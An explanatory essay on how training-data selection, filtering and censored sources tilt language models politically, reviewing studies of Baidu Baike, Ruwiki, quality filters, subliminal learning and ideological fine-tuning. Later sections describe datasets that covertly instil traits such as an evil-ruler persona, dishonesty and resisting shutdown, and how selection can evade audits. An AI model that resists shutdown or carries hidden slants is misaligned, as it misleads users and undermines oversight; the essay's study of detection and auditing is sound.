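In China and Russia, developers can choose between a censored encyclopedia and a freer one. Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, reviews edits before publication and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive topics such as national leaders. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared it with Chinese Wikipedia, which the Chinese government has blocked entirely since 2015. Baidu Baike was 16 times larger, which made it attractive as training data. It had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or on the activists Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page on Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

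Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. They took embeddings that other researchers had trained with the same method on Baidu Baike and on Wikipedia, and measured whether the words for a concept were closer to positive or to negative terms. In one test, the positive terms were words for stability and prosperity, and the negative terms were words for chaos and decline. On that test, words for democracy were half a standard deviation more negative in the Baidu Baike embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones. Words for protest and other collective action were 0.66 standard deviations more negative, and words for the Communist Party were 1.05 standard deviations more positive. Words for freedom were also clearly more negative on this test, but showed no difference on another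 that used general terms of praise and blame.

Dissidents did not fit the pattern either. On the general terms, they came out somewhat better in Baidu Baike, where the researchers had expected them to look worse. Baidu Baike probably contains too little about them to form a clear association. Two-thirds of the 18 people tested had more pages linking to them in Chinese Wikipedia, even though it is much smaller. Baidu Baike does cover democracy, which acquired negative associations.

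The choice of encyclopedia also affected a practical task. Yang and Roberts trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples each time and changing only the embeddings. With the best type of classifier, overall accuracy was nearly equal, at 82.8 per cent for Baidu Baike and 81.6 for Wikipedia, but the errors were skewed in different directions. In one headline, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A simple classifier labelled it negative with Baidu Baike's embeddings and positive with Wikipedia's. A developer who compared only the accuracy scores would have chosen Baidu Baike without noticing the difference in errors.

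Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because the two sites also differ in who edits them and what those editors know. Baidu Baike's rules bring official text in as well as keeping other text out. The study also used word embeddings, which are far simpler than current language models. It is good evidence that choosing between two large, ordinary-looking sources has political effects, but weaker evidence of how much omission contributes to them.

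Ruwiki, which went online in June 2023, began as a copy of Russian Wikipedia, which its editors then altered to conform to Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.9 million articles across the two sites. Ruwiki's editors had left 97.3 per cent unchanged and altered 1.75 per cent, and the remaining 0.92 per cent were unavailable. But the altered articles drew about 14 per cent of Russian Wikipedia's page views and included 77.5 per cent of the articles that concerned both Ukraine and Russia.

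Much of this goes beyond selection to rewriting. The largest group of changes, about 24 per cent, reassigned occupied places from Ukraine to Russia. Other changes removed links between facts. Ruwiki's editors deleted the category for people under sanctions over the conflict in Ukraine from 1,412 pages, so the pages remain but the category no longer links those people to one another or to the war. The editors also often removed references to Ukrainian government websites and added references to Russian ones.

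Ruwiki's founder has announced a plan to train language models on it. Trokhymovych and colleagues did not test any model, so the effect of this training is unknown. A developer could also train on Ruwiki by accident. If a training pool contains both encyclopedias, the Olmo team's rule of keeping only the most recently crawled version of near-identical pages could discard the original article and keep the altered one.

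### Filters with no political aim

Developers usually filter text to remove junk, but their filters remove some groups' writing more often than others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. They ran it on articles from American high school newspapers because they could match each school to census data. Larger schools and schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas received higher scores. The separate effects were modest; for example, a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees went with a one-point increase in a school's average score.

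School newspapers from counties that voted more heavily Republican in 2016 scored lower on the filter, by about 1.1 points for every 10 points of vote share, after the researchers controlled for other differences. Gururangan and colleagues left this result out of their main analysis because Republican voting is closely correlated with rural life, and they thought wealth and geography explained students' writing more plausibly than their parents' politics did. That explanation is sensible, but a filter that marks down rural prose will remove more text from Republican areas whatever the reason. School newspapers are also very different from political commentary, and the study did not measure how the filter treats conservative argument.

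The filter's scores did not track accuracy. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received statistically indistinguishable scores, and an article alleging that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93 out of 1. Style and topic affected scores more. Among students' opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points. A dissident's account of an arrest could therefore score lower simply because it was written in the first person.

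Some newer filters define quality by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a small language model predicts a document's text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these filters keep text resembling the small model's training data. *AboutMe* (2024) compared GPT-3-style filters that differed only in the collection used as the example of good text, and studied their effects using website authors' descriptions of themselves. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined how 16 filters treat African American Language. One of them, the classifier behind the FineWeb-Edu collection, was trained on a language model's ratings of how educational pages were. With filters of that kind, one model's leanings could influence the next model's training data.

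Blocklists are a blunter way to filter text. The makers of C4, a web corpus used for Google's T5 models, removed every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, first used to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the list had removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. Only 31 per cent of the removed documents were largely sexual. The others included medical, legal and political text, some of it legislative debate about same-sex marriage.

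The counts that Dodge and colleagues published also imply that the blocklist removed long documents more often than short ones. It removed about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the text, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a blocked word. A detailed investigation into a leader's sexual misconduct would almost certainly contain one, while the two-paragraph official denial might not. In that case the blocklist would drop the accusation and keep the denial, even if nobody intended to favour the leader.

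The problem has continued since C4. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering strategies they described. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in the data.

Uneven filtering does not necessarily create a partisan tilt. Ceron and colleagues suggest that variations in curation may have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political character. That is plausible for filters based on style or vocabulary, because they remove text from every political camp, though not necessarily in equal amounts. But a filter built to detect criticism of one leader would remove text almost entirely from one side, and could do so while removing far less text than an ordinary blocklist.

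## Why does reading documents one at a time miss the slant?

An inspector who suspects that a developer has tilted a corpus might read some of its documents, much as developers already run each document through a classifier for spam, abuse or prohibited content. This can catch planted text, because a planted document contains something that an honest one would not. It cannot catch selection from genuine text, even with a better classifier, because an untilted corpus could contain any of the same documents.

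### The subset argument

A document-level test passes or flags each document on its own. The test could be a keyword list, a trained classifier, a human reader or the most capable model available. Suppose every document in an honest candidate pool passes, and a developer then makes a second corpus by dropping some documents and repeating others. Every document in the second corpus also passes, because it came from the pool. This is true even if 40 per cent of the coverage of a leader is favourable in the pool and 90 per cent is favourable in the second corpus.

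This argument holds only if the documents in the honest pool pass inspection. A stricter test could flag every article praising the leader, but it would also flag the genuine praise in an honest corpus. The slanted corpus would have more flags, but to detect the slant, an inspector would have to count them and know how many to expect from an honest one.

A strict test can even create a slant if developers have to pass it. China's 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* defines a "sampling qualified rate", the percentage of sampled items that contain none of 31 listed risks. A related Chinese standard covers training data. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the standard's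 idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A developer who applied that rule to each document would drop the critics' articles and keep the officials' replies, producing a slanted corpus with a perfect score.

Real tests make mistakes, so they will usually flag some documents even in an honest pool, but this changes little. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of the pool. If the developer raises no document's share of the training text by more than a factor of *m*, the flagged share of the new corpus cannot exceed *m* per cent. In the worked example about the leader, showing the model each wire story three times multiplies that story's share by 2.1, so at most 2.1 per cent of the text would be flagged. A developer could also run the test in advance and drop whatever it flags, and the test would then flag less of the slanted corpus than of the honest one.

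The argument also assumes that the inspector does not know how often the model will train on each document or which documents the developer rejected. A folder with one copy of every document does not show that the training program will use some of them seven times. The argument does not apply to an inspector who tallies favourable and critical articles, because that is no longer a document-level test.

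### Would a random sample reveal it?

An inspector who counts favourable documents can learn a lot from a modest sample. If a share *p* of the coverage is favourable and the inspector reads *n* relevant documents drawn at random, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling mistake, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 40 per cent and 1,000 documents, it is about 1.5 percentage points. In the worked example, dropping half of the independent papers' criticism raised the favourable share from 40 to 55.6 per cent, a shift ten times as large as the standard error. Even with 100 documents, the standard error would be 4.9 points, so the shift would still be fairly clear.

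Some practical complications affect the measurement, but they wouldn't hide a large slant from a competent inspector. The inspector has to search for documents about the leader, since a random draw from the whole corpus would contain very few, and sample them in proportion to their mixture weights. A classifier that mislabels one document in ten in each direction would shrink the measured shift from about 16 points to about 12.

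The real difficulty is that the sample measures the corpus as it is. To call 55.6 per cent a shift, the inspector has to know that the figure would have been 40 per cent without the selection, and the corpus doesn't contain that information. The relationship is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of favourable documents divided by the number of critical ones:

odds in the corpus = odds in the pool × (share of favourable documents kept ÷ share of critical documents kept)

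A sample estimates only the left side. Quite different histories can produce the same corpus:

| Favourable share of the pool | Favourable documents kept | Critical documents kept | Favourable share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | all | 53% | 55.6% |
| 55.6% | all | all | 55.6% |
| 70% | 54% | all | 55.6% |

The developer favoured the leader in the first row, did nothing in the second and discriminated against him in the third. A larger sample would make the 55.6 per cent estimate more precise but would not show which row describes what happened. An inspector who assumed that honest coverage is evenly split between favourable and unfavourable would conclude that all three developers favoured the leader, including the third, which had dropped almost half of his favourable coverage.

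Scholars of media bias have the same problem with newspapers and television. D'Alessio and Allen (2000), who combined 59 studies of American presidential campaigns, distinguished three forms of bias. Statement bias is how favourable the coverage is to one party, coverage bias is how much attention each party gets, and gatekeeping bias is a preference for one party's stories. A reader can find a biased statement in a single article and can count how much coverage each party gets, but can't identify gatekeeping bias without knowing which stories the editors turned down.

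Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes how the political scientist Tim Groeling was able to see which poll results broadcasters had left out. He compared the presidential approval polls that four American networks conducted with those they reported on their evening news between 1997 and 2008. CBS was 35 per cent less likely to report a five-point fall in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise, and 33 per cent more likely to report a fall than a rise for George W. Bush. Fox News's *Special Report* leaned the other way and was 67 per cent less likely to report a rise for Clinton than a fall. A viewer who checked every broadcast figure against the original poll would have found no errors. The strength of the statistical evidence varied between networks, and the comparison does not establish anyone's motive.

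Groeling needed the polls that the networks had not broadcast. The equivalent for a corpus is the candidate pool, which commercial developers rarely release.

When researchers lack the rejected material, they can sometimes approximate it by combining the coverage of many outlets. Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda*, collected six years of vaccine coverage from nearly all Italian news outlets. They treated every event covered by at least one outlet as available news, then measured whether each outlet favoured good or bad news about vaccines. They compared the results with ratings from organisations that assess the reliability of news sites. The ratings matched how outlets told their stories fairly well, but were much less accurate about which events the outlets chose to cover. Most outlets rated reliable were roughly balanced, but a few strongly pro-science ones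 heavily favoured good news. The method cannot detect the omission of an event that every outlet ignored.

### Whose neutral standard?

An auditor without access to the pool could instead compare the corpus with a neutral standard. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points out that in an election between two candidates, researchers can check whether each gets balanced coverage. It adds that because this standard is readily available, researchers have concentrated on partisan bias in elections and studied the selection of issues and events much less.

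For politics in general, the measured slant can depend on the standard of comparison. According to Scientific American, the political scientist Tim Groseclose and the economist Jeffrey Milyo placed 20 major news outlets on the same scale as members of Congress, partly by which think tanks and policy groups they cited. Most of the outlets fell to the left of the average legislator. *Balanced US Press* (Puglisi and Snyder, 2015) instead compared newspapers with voters, using the papers' positions on ballot propositions, and found that the average newspaper was almost exactly at the median voter's position in its state.

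The two studies used different outlets and methods, so the choice of standard may not explain the whole difference between their findings. Both findings can also be true, because the median voter and the average legislator can hold different views. Puglisi and Snyder's finding of balance depended on how they grouped the issues, because newspapers were to the left of the median voter on many social issues and to the right on many economic ones, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

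Both studies measure distance from somebody's opinions, not distortion of the news. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, a critique of a later book by Groseclose, draws an analogy with employment, where a staff that doesn't reflect the population does not by itself prove that the company discriminates in hiring. A corpus can likewise differ from public opinion without any political selection. A developer can also make a corpus match public opinion by dropping accurate reports that most people dislike.

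Dividing the text equally between the two sides is no safer. If a court has convicted a minister of taking bribes, a corpus that gives equal space to his guilt and his innocence is slanted in his favour. Ceron and colleagues argue for transparency about what a corpus contains, so that people can judge it for themselves, and do not recommend equal balance as a correction. They consider real political neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance could even violate constitutions or human rights.

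A stated standard is still useful. An auditor can report that a corpus is 15 points more favourable to a leader than, say, the country's newspapers as a whole, and readers can reject that comparison if they think it is a poor one. It may be enough for someone who only wants to know which way a model might lean, but it doesn't show that the developer caused the difference, let alone intended it.

### What can a reader infer from missing evidence?

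Economists have studied a more optimistic possibility, that a suspicious enough reader can force an interested party to reveal everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can conceal any piece of data about his product but cannot misreport it, much as a developer who only selects can leave out an article but not alter it. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman reveals everything relevant to the buyer's decision.

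Suppose products have grades from 1 to 10, all equally common, and each seller can prove the grade or stay silent. If buyers took silence to mean an average product, with a grade of 5.5, every seller with a grade of 6 or more would prove it. The silent sellers would then have an average grade of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would prove it too. This continues until only sellers with a grade of 1 stay silent, and buyers are right to take silence as a sign of the worst grade.

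The result depends on the buyer being able to tell that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that this means the buyer can verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying the case where the buyer doesn't know, and can't check, how many data items the salesman has, but leaves it open. When the buyer can't tell whether the salesman had any data to begin with, silence may mean only that he had none, so a salesman with bad news can stay silent without revealing that he has it.

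An auditor of a corpus is usually in that weaker position. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* items. The salesman reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer correctly infers that the rest are no better than the worst of those. To know how much to discount the report, the buyer needs to know *N*. If an auditor receives 1,000 articles about a leader from a pool of 1,100, there was little room for selection. If the pool held a million, the same 1,000 articles would reveal very little about it. Auditors could therefore use their suspicion much more effectively if developers had to disclose the size of the pool in a verifiable form. The European template for training-data summaries does not require this.

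People are also less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer, even when they know exactly how the evidence was selected. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the guessed side of 100, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

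Suppose the first number is 130, the participant guesses "above", and the computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. The visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, where the possible values average 70, so the best estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110. Many participants averaged only the numbers they could see. Among those who followed a stable rule, 87 per cent either made exactly the right correction for the hidden numbers or made none. A reminder to think about the hidden numbers reduced neglect of them by about half, which suggests that many participants had not thought of them.

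A similar reminder might help people who inspect corpora, but it would not tell them how large a correction to make. Enke's participants knew the selection rule and the range of possible values, but an outside auditor typically knows neither. A model in pretraining makes no such correction, because it learns only from the documents that remain. It may learn from other text that censorship exists, and may mention it when asked, but this does not change the balance of coverage it learned from.

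In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) studied how selected evidence affects people who reason correctly about everything they receive. Their example was the American tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. In their computer simulation, scientists compare a familiar option that succeeds half the time with a new one that is slightly better. Policymakers, who start out sceptical of the new option, update their beliefs using results from some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends them real results, but only those that make the new option look worse.

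Under many settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist passed on convenient results, including some the policymakers had already counted, but hid none of the results they received directly from scientists. His method is therefore closer to raising a mixture weight than to omission. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

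The method works because honest research produces mixed results. If the better option succeeds 55 per cent of the time and each study has ten trials, about a quarter of the studies will still record more failures than successes. With 1,000 trials per study, fewer than one in a thousand would, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to share. Selection from a text corpus has the same limit, because a developer cannot assemble a favourable picture if the corpus contains nothing favourable, but almost all political leaders have had something favourable written about them.

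Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing real results selectively was often more effective than funding research and publishing only the convenient findings. They consider outright fraud unnecessary, riskier and often even less effective. A developer who wanted to slant a model would have similar reasons to select genuine articles rather than forge them. Selective sharing is also common without a central propagandist. Tech Policy Press' *Addressing the Dangers of Misrepresenting Scientific Evidence Online* describes an analysis of 5 million tweets about masks, in which people built opposing bodies of evidence by promoting some studies and disparaging others.

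The simulation is idealised, with a few dozen agents at most, and it does not show how much the tobacco campaign mattered. It does give another reason to doubt that equal balance is neutral. Weatherall and colleagues argue that journalists who try to be fair to both sides of a scientific dispute can unintentionally mislead the public in the same way as the propagandist, because giving both sides equal space misrepresents the evidence when it favours one of them.

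### When the whole set looks harmless

In all these cases, the selected evidence is about the matter in dispute. Someone who read every selected article about the leader and compared them with the pool they were chosen from could see what the developer had done. Recent experiments on post-training data suggest that this is not always possible.

The research began with model-generated text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the data contained only numbers. The effect occurred only when both models had the same base model, which limits how far it could spread.

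*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from selection alone. The researchers started with ordinary preference data, in which each row contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. They removed rows related to a chosen trait and picked a subset of the rest. Models trained on such subsets came to prefer a particular animal, replied in a language absent from the data, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. Unlike the owl experiment, this also worked across different families of models.

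Their explanation is that almost every row has a tiny statistical association with almost any trait, even one unrelated to it in meaning. For example, if 10,000 rows each push a model one unit towards or away from a trait, the pushes in a random set mostly cancel and typically leave a total of around 100 units. In a set chosen so that they all push the same way, the total is 10,000. A reader would find nothing suspicious in any single row, and might find nothing in the whole set either, because no row mentions the trait. In lecture notes on the research, Syla and Li (2026) conclude that dataset audits must consider aggregate effects as well as individual examples.

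These subsets can sometimes be detected. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that training on a chosen subset strengthened the trait more than training on a random one, and presented an automated method that recovered descriptions of the hidden trait from the data. But that method works by finding what the rows have in common in their effect on a model, which is very different from reading them.

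The traits in these experiments were animals, languages and personas, so the results don't show that a developer could instil loyalty to a party this way. Preference data is also used in post-training, where a small set of examples has a large influence. In pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens, a political slant is more likely to come from text that is openly about politics. Still, a preference for one animal over others is structurally similar to a preference for one party, so the method might also work for parties.

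Developers have sometimes failed to predict what their own data would do to a model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of business-skills examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, and that turned out after deployment to have made the model more dishonest. The paper also lists earlier experiments in which narrow datasets, on subjects such as the names of birds and cities, had side effects that included a pro-Israel slant.

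Ye and colleagues built an automated search for such datasets and collected 6,575 of them, each with about 150 rows. Together, the datasets produced eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing like a person from the nineteenth century. The team then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to choose which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, the team had 168 predictions from 21 researchers.

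Many datasets caused more than one behaviour, so the team counted an answer as correct if it named any of them. It also reported how often people and a frontier model identified the behaviour that the search had aimed for:

| | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| Frontier model | 86% | 57% |

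The model's 86 per cent overstates its skill. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets caused. Anyone who gave that answer every time, without reading the data, would have scored about 67 per cent, which is higher than the researchers' score. The 57 per cent is better evidence of skill, but a real auditor would not have a list of eight possibilities to choose from. When AI auditors had to suggest four side effects without a list, they missed the intended one for 19 per cent of the whole collection.

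Ye and colleagues do not attribute the researchers' low score to a lack of effort. The participants all passed the attention check, spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each trial, and opened more than the ten rows shown by default in 35 per cent of trials. In the other trials they judged a dataset of about 150 rows from only ten, so the study does not show how well they would have done if they had read every row.

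It also provides little direct evidence about selection, because models had written or rewritten nearly all of the datasets. Only four of the 6,575 datasets came from a version of Aden-Ali and colleagues' selection method, which keeps existing rows unchanged. Ye and colleagues had expected a low yield, because they applied the method to ordinary sample answers rather than the preference data it was designed for. The methods based on subliminal learning did best when the target was a preference. One such target was siding with a fictional alien civilisation against humanity, the closest of the eight behaviours to an allegiance.

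Side effects that were hard to predict also appeared less consistently across models. The team trained five other models on each dataset. The intended behaviour appeared in all five for 84 per cent of the datasets where all three AI auditors had identified it in a multiple-choice test, compared with 53 per cent of those where all three had missed it.

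## Does the political make-up of a corpus carry over into the model?

If the arithmetic of mixture weights is roughly right, a model's political answers should follow the balance of its training text. Ceron and colleagues measured the political opinions in six training datasets, questioned the models trained on them about the same issues, and found that the models' answers closely matched the opinions in the data. But developers had already chosen these datasets, so the study can't show what different data would have done. Other researchers have tested this by changing the data themselves.

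### The political content of six datasets

Ceron and colleagues chose Olmo 3 and two older open models, Falcon2 and Pythia, because they wanted models whose training data did not overlap. Any similarity between the models would then not come from shared documents. For Olmo 3, they also examined the mid-training mix and two post-training sets. One set contains sample conversations for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The other contains pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

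The team analysed between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and when their labels differed, the team always used the same model's label.

| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
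| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Sample conversations | Olmo 3 fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4 per cent of the documents in the first four datasets took a side, compared with 2.5 per cent in the two post-training sets. But the political part of the post-training data leans much further to the left.

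The classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning texts than of right-leaning ones. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, it found 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. On 145 hand-labelled documents from Olmo's own corpus, it found 81 per cent of the left-leaning documents and 89 per cent of the right-leaning ones. This difference makes the datasets look less left-leaning than they are. If the rates for news applied to all of Dolma 3, its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text would rise from 1.77 to about 2.25.

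The classifier's false positives are harder to assess. It assigned a side to 14 per cent of the neutral news articles. Since neutral documents make up more than 90 per cent of every dataset, even a far lower rate could account for many of the documents counted as political. The team also checked the balance by news outlet and again found more left-leaning sources, but 74 of the 94 outlets on its list counted as left-leaning. The finding that left-leaning material outnumbers right-leaning material is fairly secure, but the exact ratios are uncertain.

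The instructions to the classifier also defined left and right by American party politics, with "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. So a document classified as left-leaning might be centrist in Sweden.

A single ratio can hide differences between subjects. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) analysed 15 politically sensitive topics in the web corpus C4 and found strong progressive leanings on social and cultural topics, such as gender equality and abortion rights, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. It also reported evidence from correlations and a fine-tuning experiment that such leanings can carry over into a model's answers.

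### What does a correlation of 0.88 show?

To measure the models' opinions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements, such as a proposal for free childcare, from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They varied the wording and the instructions, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement. They combined the answers into a score from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour) on each of eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment.

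A second classifier labelled the positions that documents took on the same issues. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the dataset's score is (*S* − *O*) ÷ (*S* + *O*), so 75 supporting documents and 25 opposing ones give 0.5. On average across the issues, 77 per cent of this classifier's labels matched human labels.

The scores for the data and the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for Olmo 3, depending on the stage, and was 0.88 for Falcon2. Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. Five of the seven comparisons in the average involve Olmo 3, so they are not seven independent tests.

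Each correlation also rests on only eight points, one per issue. For Falcon2, the confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, which is compatible with anything from a moderate link to a nearly perfect one. A correlation does not measure the size of the lean, and would still be 1 if every one of a model's scores were half its corpus's score. The result is therefore not evidence that doubling the lean of a corpus would double the lean of the model.

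Base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, often answer such questions inconsistently. Olmo's base model and Falcon2 had no clear position on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four and gave many invalid answers. This noise probably weakened the correlation more than it inflated it. The left-leaning texts that the first classifier missed would matter little if it missed them evenly across issues, but could otherwise raise or lower the correlation.

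A larger difficulty is that the four pretraining and mid-training datasets are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their scores. If a model has a correlation of *a* with its own corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of *b* with another, the model's correlation with the other corpus is at least *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). With *a* at 0.88 and *b* at 0.96, that minimum is 0.71, so a model would correlate fairly strongly even with a corpus it was not trained on.

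A base model learns only from its corpus, so its opinions must come from there in some way, but they need not result from the proportions of supporting and opposing documents. The model might take its positions mainly from a few kinds of text, or the wording of the questions might make certain answers more likely. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish that altering the data would shift a model proportionally.

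### Why ordinary filtering changes so little

The four datasets were filtered differently, but all leaned the same way on every issue and differed only in how strongly. The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated of the four, differed significantly from both Olmo datasets on foreign and economic policy. This pattern is the evidence for the suggestion that curation has a limited effect on a corpus's politics.

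This evidence reveals little about deliberate selection, because none of these developers set out to filter by opinion. A filter aimed at one side could reverse the ratio of left to right by removing very little text. In the Dolma 3 sample of 473,837 documents, the classifier labelled 18,196 as left-leaning and 10,260 as right-leaning. Removing 7,936 left-leaning documents, or 1.7 per cent of the sample, would make the two sides equal. Removing about 12,400, or 2.6 per cent, would reverse the original ratio.

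### Experiments that change the data

Early experiments gave very different estimates of how easily political text moves a model. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further training on partisan text mostly produced small shifts. The one large exception was RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit forums, which moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale of social values from 10 (conservative) to −10 (liberal). On average, social media moved RoBERTa's social values by 1.60 points and news by 0.64. The researchers then built detectors of hate speech and misinformation from the partisan models. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the detectors treated different identity groups and news sources differently.

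In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) got much larger effects from much less text. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six political topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer that avoided obvious party labels. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from one side of one topic. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), some shifts approached the maximum of 2. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race also made it lean strongly to the right on science. As few as 100 pairs could shift a model, and the effect persisted when political examples made up only 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

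The two methods use different amounts of text and also teach the model different things. From a partisan news article, a model learns how one outlet writes, whereas from a question with a partisan answer it learns directly how to respond when a user asks for an opinion. The fine-tuning result can't be used to predict the effect of pretraining, where 2 per cent of the data would be tens of billions of tokens and the model would not yet be an assistant.

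Fine-tuning data can shift a model's politics without looking partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers that were factually defensible and passed a moderation check. The model's views shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Its score on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the change. Training on ordinary-looking advice about workplace policy and personal finance had similar effects.

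The experiment closest to choosing between two sources uses encyclopedias. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) measured how often open models accepted a user's argument during a five-turn debate in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users, even when users from both sides defended the same position. For example, both might oppose a tax rise, the left-leaning user because it burdens workers and the right-leaning user because it expands the state.

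The researchers then fine-tuned models on either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, using the same 52,304 articles from each. They found that changing the political training text could largely erase or reverse the preference for left-leaning users. Matching the articles rules out a difference in subject matter, but the two encyclopedias also differ in style and authorship, so the result cannot be attributed to their politics alone. *State media control influences large language models* likewise reports that further training on Chinese state-scripted news made a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese state.

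Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found some evidence against a carry-over in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. Fine-tuning changed models' scores on that questionnaire, but politically rich text shifted them no differently from neutral text. A change measured after training a model on one partisan dataset could therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning rather than a political one. This is much less of a problem for experiments with opposing datasets, since a general effect would move the model the same way whichever side's text it received.

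### Does the model keep the proportions?

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the political mixture of fine-tuning data. They took 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, reworded some of them for training, and built 11 datasets in which the share of Democratic answers rose from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these datasets, in some cases adding DPO or reinforcement learning afterwards.

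On questions covered in training, models trained on mostly Democratic answers gave those answers even more often than they appeared in the dataset, and the same held for Republican answers. An ideal learner would have reproduced the proportions exactly. The exaggeration also appeared in the full range of probabilities, so it was not just a result of models reporting their leading answer. Diluting the opinions with general training data did not remove it. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the proportions in the training data.

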